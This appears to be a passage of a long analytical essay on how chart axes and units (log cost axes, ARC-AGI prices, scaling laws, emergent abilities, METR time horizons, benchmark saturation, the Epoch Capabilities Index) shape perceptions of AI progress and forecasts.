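The $30,000 figure is Ord's own extrapolation, from a thread responding to the first revision (Ord, 2025). Many people had told Ord that the cost of o3 would soon come down, but the estimate had instead risen tenfold. On the revised chart, o3 was barely above the o1 trend, and its special training on the puzzles could easily have explained the difference. Ord was more impressed by o3-mini, a smaller model that broke the trend with a thousandth of the compute. Ord also estimated that the expensive run produced about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to solve puzzles that Ord's ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes.

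The second revision undid most of the first. With the cheaper run back at $26, o3 again looks clearly better than o1, much as it did to Ord in January 2025. The model, the puzzles and the answers stayed the same throughout. A tenfold change in an assumed price moves a point by one labelled step on a log axis, which was enough to change a careful reader's conclusion.

### Ord's forecast and what happened to the price

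Ord also estimated when o3's result would become affordable. The expensive run cost about $3,000 per puzzle in January 2025, and Ord put the cost of paying an untrained person at $3, so the price had to fall by a factor of 1,000. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3 a year, while the price of compute fell by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Together, these cut the cost by a factor of about 4 a year, or 4⁵ = 1,024 over five years. By this estimate, OpenAI had shown what people would be able to buy at an ordinary price in 2030. Ord's best guess was that AI would beat o3's score at human-level cost in less than six years.

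In a December 2025 note that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per puzzle. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the cost had fallen roughly 390-fold since the o3 preview. That fall took one year, whereas at Ord's rate it would have taken about 4.3 years.

By then the price was only about twice the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, at $1.87 per puzzle, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. A system that can solve 85% of the harder puzzles for less than $2 each can almost certainly match o3's score on the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for less than $5. ARC Prize's *Results* has an entry for GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6, dated 9 July 2026, so the thousandfold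 fall that Ord expected to take about five years probably took less than eighteen months.

The 390-fold fall is partly due to its starting point, an expensive o3 run that made 1,024 attempts at every puzzle, far more than later systems needed. The cheaper o3 run is a fairer baseline. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.493 per puzzle in November 2025. The o3 preview cost $26 per puzzle for almost the same score, so the cost fell about 53-fold in eleven months. The post compares Gemini 3 Pro with the older $200 estimate instead, which would make the fall about 400-fold. Even a 53-fold fall is far above Ord's factor of 4.

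Ord's forecast may have gone wrong because it used Epoch's rate, which came from training and which he had warned might not carry over to inference. Prices on ARC-AGI may also have fallen unusually fast. Chollet and colleagues write that four leading AI companies reported ARC-AGI results in 2025, and that the benchmark suffered from new forms of contamination, in which models learn a test's format and typical patterns during training. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for frontier models fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year across benchmarks, which is probably a safer guide to prices in general. ARC Prize came closer than Ord in December 2024, when it advised readers to plan for o3's abilities to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

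"Human-level cost" has no single value, because it depends on what is counted. For ARC-AGI-3, a later version made up of interactive games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that human testers were paid about $12.78 per game before bonuses. If one counts only the electricity that would power a human brain for the time a game takes, the cost is less than a tenth of a cent.

### Comparisons at equal cost

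Later results allow the comparison that Ord could not make in January 2025. The table below pairs models that cost nearly the same per puzzle. The o3 and GPT-5 results come from ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* and The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and the GPT-5.2 result comes from *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

| Benchmark | Model | Released | Cost per puzzle | Score |
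|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (high) | April 2025 | $0.50 | 60.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | $0.51 | 65.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $0.49 | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | $1.90 | 52.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.5 | First half of 2026 | $1.87 | 85.0% |

At about 50 cents per puzzle, scores were 14 points higher in November 2025 than in April. At a little under $2 per puzzle, scores on the harder puzzles rose 32 points in about half a year. Neither gain came from spending more per puzzle, so these results do not fit the worry that recent progress only reflects bigger inference bills.

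Within a single generation of models, however, diminishing returns were still clearly visible. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $15.72 per puzzle, which was about eight times the cost of GPT-5.2 Thinking for only 1.3 more points. A company called Poetiq built a program that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. Chollet and colleagues report that this raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The gain was 23 points for a 38-fold increase in cost, or about 14.5 points per tenfold increase. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* similarly reports that a given model's curve tends to level off as its thinking time increases.

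Ord was therefore right about the shape of the curve and wrong about how fast the curve would move.

More reasoning doesn't always cost more. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, on the games of ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, the whole test cost $38,166 at low effort, for a score of 17.5%, and $26,098 at maximum effort, for 62.7%. In a second set-up, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, the cost fell at every step up in effort, from $23,457 with no reasoning to $17,332 at the maximum. A plausible reason is that the model wastes fewer moves when it reasons more, and every move costs money. On a chart with cost on a logarithmic x-axis, these points would run upwards and to the left. Ord's argument treats cost as an input that someone chooses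 and the score as the result, but in a long game the cost also depends on how well the model plays.

### Steady gains from growing inputs

Logarithmic returns look discouraging when one considers how little the next dollar adds. But if inputs grow exponentially, returns rise steadily over time, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Suppose spending per task in the invented example grows fourfold each year. The logarithm of 4 is about 0.60, so the score rises by 20 × 0.60, or about 12 points a year. Anyone who plots the score against the date on linear axes will see real, steady progress.

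Falling prices have the same effect as rising spending. If spending grows by a factor g each year and the price of a given result falls by a factor h, the yearly gain is b × log₁₀(g × h). With b = 20 and constant spending, Ord's factor of 4 for prices also produces about 12 points a year, and a tenfold fall produces 20. If spending grows fourfold while prices fall fourfold, the gain is about 24 points. The formula assumes that the slope, b, stays the same, so it leaves out any improvement in slope, and it stops working as the score nears 100%.

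Ord describes the training side in similar terms in *The Scaling Paradox*. On the Epoch AI estimates available in early 2025, compute for leading models had grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms had divided the compute needed by about 3 each year. Together, these amount to roughly a 12-fold yearly increase in "effective compute". Ord objects that an algorithm that cuts the compute needed to a third leaves the exponential relationship in place, and that computer scientists don't usually count this as great progress. That is fair as computer science, but for an official who wants to know what AI will be able to do in three years, the line's continued movement to the left matters more than its slope.

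Of the two contributions, growth in spending is less likely to last. Five years of fourfold growth multiply a budget by about a thousand, and no company can keep that up for long. If growth in spending slowed from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, its contribution in the example would drop from 12 points a year to 3.5. A log-x chart would not show this slowdown, because it has no time axis. A chart of scores over time would show it, but only after it had begun.

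The shape of the curve can matter little when a single result is worth a great deal. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that logarithmic returns limit widespread use, but considers the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. Few people would then care about the average price of a percentage point. The reply leaves open whether such thresholds exist. Some open problems are within reach of AI, however. OpenAI describes how GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a proof for an open question in statistical learning theory, which the researchers verified and discussed with outside experts. The example does not show how much a solution costs or whether a cheaper query would have worked. But an official who cares about research breakthroughs or dangerous capabilities should consider the best result available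 at any feasible price, as well as what ordinary users can afford.

### Loss and capability

Diminishing returns look even worse in the scaling laws for training. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.05 for compute, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰). Data and model size have larger exponents, so they need to grow less. With Ord's rounding, halving the loss takes about 2,000 times (2¹¹) as much data or about 8,000 times (2¹³) as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each figure assumes that nothing else limits the model's performance.

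Ord adds that exponents as large as 20, 13 and 11 are very rare in statistical relationships. A cost that grows as the 20th power of quality is technically better than an exponential one, but it still grows enormously over any range that matters.

Halving the loss is a strange target, however, because text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated this floor at 1.69 for its data. A model with a loss of 2.00 could then improve by at most 0.31. If its loss fell to 1.85, it would have covered about half of that distance, although the raw loss would have fallen by only 7.5%. Ord notes that the compute curve in the same paper bends away from a straight line on a log-log chart and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling, but a floor also produces such a bend.

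More importantly, loss measures prediction error, and a percentage fall in loss doesn't show how much more useful a model has become. Ord estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, each 70-fold increase cuts the loss by about 19%. A change of roughly that size separated GPT-2, which often became incoherent after a few sentences, from GPT-3, which could translate, summarise and answer questions from a handful of examples.

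Ord accepts that value may scale better than loss, and adds in *The Scaling Paradox* that leading figures in AI companies saw plenty of room to raise spending before costs exceeded the benefits. If doubling compute more than doubled revenue, it would make sense to invest as much as possible, even with diminishing returns on the technical measure.

### When a log-x axis creates a sudden jump

A logarithmic cost axis can make costly progress look steady, as shown above, but it can also make steady progress look abrupt when cost and score are related differently. Suppose each extra unit of compute adds the same amount to the score, which rises from zero to 100% at 10,000 units. On a linear axis, this is a straight line. On a log axis that runs from 1 to 10,000, the score is 1% halfway across the chart and only 10% three-quarters of the way across, so the other 90 percentage points are gained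 in the final quarter. To a reader, the system would seem to have been able to do almost nothing for a long time and then to have suddenly learned.

Curves of this kind caused a dispute over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. They plotted scores for dozens of tasks, mostly against training compute on a log axis. GPT-3 models' scores on arithmetic with numbers of a few digits, for example, stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose sharply. The finding worried people who work on AI safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

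Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Most of these tests gave credit only for a fully correct answer. The table shows how such a rule affects the scores of a hypothetical model that has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently. Its accuracy per digit rises by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute.

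| Compute | Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

On a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, the middle column is a straight line and the last column looks like a breakthrough, although both describe the same model. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the sharp rises in the GPT-3 models' performance largely became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranked the right option first.

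The scoring rule explains why a curve is sharp, and the log axis helps explain why the rise comes so late. A model with a tenth of the compute of the largest one is most of the way across a typical chart with a log compute axis, but only a tenth of the way across a linear one. If an ability appears between those two models, the log chart shows a long flat stretch and then a jump at the far right, while the linear chart shows a short flat stretch and then a rise over the remaining nine-tenths of its width. Neither chart is wrong, but only the log chart makes the ability look like a surprise after a long period of failure.

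Later work suggests that neither side was entirely right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted performance against loss instead of compute. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Some thresholds therefore seem to be real, but they may be partly predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the size of the shift to estimate when it would appear without the extra training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute as the largest they had used, which gives only about a year's notice at recent rates of growth.

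Partial credit is also not always the right standard. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and a computer program that is nearly correct may not run. Anyone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs to know when it can complete the whole task, and on that measure the jump in the table's last column is real. The smoother measure is useful because it can give warning of such a jump.

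In ARC Prize's list of ARC-AGI-3 results, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.78% with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 to 99.95% with GPT-6 in September, a change ARC Prize called a noticeable step. ARC Prize also observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, as one would expect if each game had a true threshold. But a jump can also depend heavily on the test set-up. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 98.0% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

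## Charts of capability over time and what their units mean

Charts that reach a wider audience usually plot some measure of ability against the date, rather than against cost or compute like those in the last section. The best-known one comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It shows each model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes who relies on it: optimists who expect machines to do most of what a skilled person can do, people who fear a catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed their companies' strategies. All of them are projecting the same trend forward, so it matters what the chart measures.

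### How METR builds the chart

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 collection has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals to do it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians.

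Next, each AI model attempts the tasks several times on its own, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes people time t. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h and β are fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a 12-hour horizon, that is three hours if β is 1 and 45 minutes if β is 0.5.

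Finally, METR plots h against the model's release date. METR does not use the dates to fit the curves, so it did not build exponential growth into the method. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but do not dispute the growth.

A model that succeeds half the time at a given task length may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, though readers can easily mistake the figure for a 50% chance on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who ran GPT-5 again after a failure would often get another failure.

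The original trend, published in March 2025, was a doubling of time horizons about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* converts this to growth of about 3.3-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, after METR had added longer and harder tasks. That is 3.3 doublings a year, or roughly tenfold growth (2^3.3 ≈ 10). The best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

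### The same growth on two axes

Suppose a horizon had grown exactly tenfold a year and reached 27 hours in November 2026. The table gives its height on a chart 20 centimetres tall, with 27 hours at the top. The log axis starts at 1.6 minutes.

| November of | Horizon | Height on a linear axis | Height on a log axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6 minutes | 0.02 cm | 0 cm |
| 2024 | 16 minutes | 0.2 cm | 6.7 cm |
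| 2025 | 2.7 hours | 2 cm | 13.3 cm |
| 2026 | 27 hours | 20 cm | 20 cm |

When growth is exponential, a linear chart scaled to the latest value always puts the apparent turning point just before the present, because each earlier value is a fixed fraction of the latest one. On the linear axis here, nine-tenths of the rise comes in the last year, so the earlier years look flat and AI seems to take off in late 2025. If the trend continued and someone redrew the chart in November 2027 with 270 hours at the top, the curve would have the same shape, but the 27-hour point would be two centimetres up and the take-off would seem to begin in late 2026.

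The log axis has no such false turning point, but it can make rapid growth look modest. The step from 1.6 to 16 minutes takes up as much room as the step from 2.7 to 27 hours, although the first adds less than a quarter of an hour of skilled work and the second adds about 24 hours. Differences between growth rates also look smaller. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 35-fold and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 1,000-fold, but on a log chart the second line rises only about twice as far as the first. Unless they read the labels, the chart does little to correct readers who already underestimate exponential growth.

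If the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, the line on a log chart would bend, but on a linear chart a reader would struggle to tell the change from continued doubling every seven months.

Readers of the linear chart may also take hours as a measure of ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later and has a horizon of about twelve. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more ability than the whole earlier history of AI, which hardly anyone believes. Yet Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) made the same assumption when it reported METR's finding as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found a doubling in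 the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time people need for them.

### Whether equal steps are equal

The log chart rests on a different assumption, that each doubling of the horizon is the same-sized step. In METR's formula, a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need for it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing the straight line with a curve that could bend but never fall, and they used the same curve for every model.

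The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took them two minutes. If a model's 50% point lies in this stretch, its horizon can grow a great deal from a small improvement. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps and take up the same height on a log axis. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon differed little on tasks of any length.

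Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on tasks held out from the fitting better than METR-style estimates did, on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree on the strongest models, so the correction changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of current capability. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the collection should follow the straight line. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise sharply even if models improved little, and an unusually steep stretch would make progress seem to stall.

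Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each AI an ability score, based on its results across all the tasks rather than on where its curve crosses 50%. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published points, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizon estimates were. METR's log chart may therefore be a better picture of ability at these tasks than of time horizons.

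If β is the same for all models, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on every task by 2^β. With β = 1, a model that had even odds on a task now has odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and one that succeeded 80% of the time now succeeds 89% of the time. A common β is a reasonable assumption, since METR found that it predicted unseen results better than a separate β for each model. Equal steps on the chart therefore multiply the odds of solving METR's tasks by equal factors, which makes them a respectable unit, though a narrower one than "ability".

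The exponential growth may also come partly from how the time people need increases with difficulty. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, an AI that improves by one step every few months will show an exponentially growing horizon, even though its improvement is steady. METR's data give some support to this. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractors METR timed. If familiarity with the code can make one competent engineer ten times as fast as another, a tenfold longer horizon may be a smaller gain in ability than it sounds. But employers pay for labour by the hour, so hours are a natural unit for estimating how much work AI could take over, and for that purpose the exponential growth itself matters.

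The growth rate also depends on how one defines the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used METR's data to find the longest tasks at which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, which is about 80-fold growth a year. Over the same period, the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months, or about 3.4-fold a year. Part of the reason for the gap is that human and AI success rates both fall as tasks get longer, and when two falling curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in one moves their crossing point a long way. The arithmetic behind the faster figure is sound, but extrapolating from it would be reckless.

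### Errors of level and errors of slope

Most critics of the chart attack the human task times. The effect of an error in those times on a log axis depends on whether it changes them all by the same factor. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also half as long, so the whole line moves down by the same distance and the doubling time stays the same. If the percentage error grows with task length, the line tilts and the doubling time changes.

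*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November, tests how much such errors matter. METR treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known, although many of these times rest on a few attempts or on a guess. Including this uncertainty in the calculation changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would lengthen or shorten them by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would lengthen them by 28% to 47%.

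At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error amounts to 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. That is tolerable for a forecaster who wants to know when AI will manage month-long software projects. It is a bigger problem for a regulator who has written a particular horizon into a rule, because a model could be well above or below the threshold without anyone being able to tell.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger engineers working on the harder tasks, a possible source of bias. The longest tasks are a weak point regardless, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote for METR that systematic errors in the long tasks could lead it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

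Witkin, the harshest critic, thinks in *Against the METR graph* that the data on how long tasks take humans are too poor to support any conclusion. METR recruited its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original study had only about three successful attempts per task. METR paid contractors by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, but Witkin argues that the average contractor still earned more by going slowly. The contractors also lacked the background that people have at work, which is why METR's own engineers were much faster.

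Witkin disputes the view that all this affects only the scale, arguing that the errors are probably uneven. Very short tasks can't get much shorter, but an expert might finish a supposedly long task in a fraction of the time. That would compress the scale and lengthen the true doubling time. The objection is sound, and one can estimate its effect. Suppose experts are no faster than contractors on one-minute tasks but ten times as fast on 27-hour tasks, with the difference growing evenly on a log scale in between. The doubling time would then be about 5.2 months instead of 3.6, and horizons would still grow about fivefold a year, instead of tenfold.

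METR's doubling time could also understate progress, at least among the shorter tasks, because the measured times may understate how much longer one task is than another. METR watched recordings of its contractors and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If two tasks take 10 and 20 minutes, including five minutes of reading each, the actual work takes 5 and 15 minutes, so the second task is three times as long, not twice. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* makes a similar point about people who already know the context, for whom the ratio between two tasks might be larger than the measured one.

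Some of Witkin's other objections now look weaker. Witkin expected the uncertainty in the human times to be enormous if anyone calculated it, but when ErnestScribbler included it, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. That calculation accounts for chance variation, but not for bias in how the people were chosen. Witkin also worried that models had seen many of the tasks or their solutions during training. METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, and most changed by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR traced the difference to a handful of optimisation problems, which Anthropic said it had not trained on.

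One of Witkin's readers replied that the sensible question is how much the graph should change one's mind, and that the answer can't be "not at all". That seems right about the direction and rough speed of progress, but precise readings for single models are much harder to defend. Kwa gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and reports having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

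For Opus 4.6, Cotra reports an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On a log axis, the part of the interval above the estimate looks about twice as long as the part below it, but in hours it is eight times as long. The interval was so wide because the model had solved most of the tasks METR could give it. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

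The choice of curve also starts to matter near the top of the range. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

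Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, comes to the opposite conclusion about the 80% horizons and thinks they are about ten times too long. METR's curve doesn't account for some tasks being much harder than others that take people just as long. Correcting for this shortens the 80% horizon, because the hard tasks lower it more than the easy ones raise it. Moss adds that the correction would change forecasts by at most about a year, because it too is a shift in level.

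Moss's title refers to a deeper problem for forecasts, which is that several kinds of growth fit the same points. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Even so, curves that differ little within the data can differ hugely outside it. Kwa mentions a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which changing one assumption about how much faster than exponentially horizons will grow can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Extending a straight line through the points on a log chart hides that choice, because it assumes steady exponential growth.

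### Test tasks and work inside companies

METR says the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an AI can run by itself. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. METR also compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

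The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A program can score all of them, none involves working with other people, and a single mistake ruins few of them. Witkin points out that in the original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they were similar for mathematics and programming, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which is some evidence that models are improving at more than programming.

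The November 2026 update covered work where success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers, so a briefing that quotes it without this condition overstates what METR found.

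The day after the update, the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. It used 80% time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. For the same models, the horizons expected from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In a second comparison, the expected horizon for the best models on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

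If the ratio of 33 stayed constant, it would be another error of level, putting work inside OpenAI five doublings, or about 18 months, behind the benchmarks. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's trend predict. If that continues, the two lines will keep moving apart on a log chart, and no constant ratio will convert one into the other. This slower growth is the most serious challenge to the way people use METR's chart, though the finding rests on only a few months of data.

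Naam's post lists three replies from critics. First, Naam estimated the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark scores, rather than using METR's measurements, and the index may not be the ideal basis. Second, Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead of the other two companies. Third, impossible tasks may make the measured horizon very short even for an excellent model. If 15% of a company's tasks can't be done at all, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. To reach 50%, it would need only 59% of the others, so impossible tasks would matter much less.

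All three replies could account for part of the gap, but a factor of 33 is large, and METR's own findings on messy tasks point in the same direction as Naam's. Naam's evidence shows that converting a horizon on well-specified tasks into hours of office work is risky, though it does not show that the benchmark trend is false.

### Percentage scores and saturation

Most benchmarks don't have a unit as concrete as hours. They report the percentage of tasks solved, which looks like a natural scale because it runs from 0 to 100. This percentage usually ranks models correctly, at least for the kind of task tested, but it doesn't measure how much better one model is than another. Scoring 60% on a mathematics benchmark doesn't make a model twice as good at mathematics as one that scores 30%.

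The distance between two scores on a benchmark chart depends partly on which tasks the designer chose. Suppose a benchmark has 300 problems, and 60 of them can be solved with the same trick. A model that learns the trick gains 20 points at once, which looks like a breakthrough on the chart. If only three of the 300 problems could be solved that way, the same advance would add one point and the line would barely rise.

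Scores also flatten near 100%, a problem researchers call saturation. The table shows a model that improves by the same amount at each step, meaning that its odds of solving a task multiply by about 2.7.

| Step | Score | Gain in points | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 5% |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 0.7% |

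A reader who looked only at the score column would conclude that progress had almost stopped, even though the last column shows failures falling by about half or more at every step, which may matter more to a hospital or a bank. Neither column can show whether AI is slowing down, because scores on a scale with a maximum have to flatten as they approach it. On ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's best score is already 99.95%, a later model can improve by at most 0.05 percentage points.

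Scores may stop short of 100% because some tasks are faulty. Kwa gives the example of a benchmark on which faulty tasks keep every model stuck at 98%. Measuring the length of task that models complete 99% of the time would then give zero for all of them.

METR's data show how much the choice of unit affects the impression of progress. o3 solved about 66% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and Opus 4.5 about 75%. On the time horizon chart, measured in hours, Opus 4.5 is about twice as high as GPT-5 and three times as high as o3. From the same test results, a sceptic could report a gain of nine percentage points after seven months of heavy investment, and an enthusiast could report that AI's time horizon had tripled.

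### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to avoid saturation is to combine many benchmarks, so that harder ones still distinguish models that score near the maximum on easier ones. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI fits all three to the scores of some 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. No benchmark has to cover the whole range of capability, because scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two on the same scale.

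Epoch's formula has the same form as METR's, with capability in place of the logarithm of the horizon and benchmark difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. The main difference, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that Epoch does not tie its scale to anything outside the tests, such as hours of work. Epoch can therefore use almost any benchmark, but its scores are harder to interpret.

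The zero and the size of a point on Epoch's index are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius. Epoch first placed GPT-5 at 2.7 and later, after changing the scale, at 150, so a rise from 150 to 165 can't be called a 10% improvement. On the index, a ten-point gain counts as the same amount of progress at the bottom as at the top, but only because Epoch assumed that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. If one stretched the upper half of the capability scale to twice its length, and stretched the upper part of every benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores and the order of the models would stay the same, but a straight line of progress over time would bend upwards.

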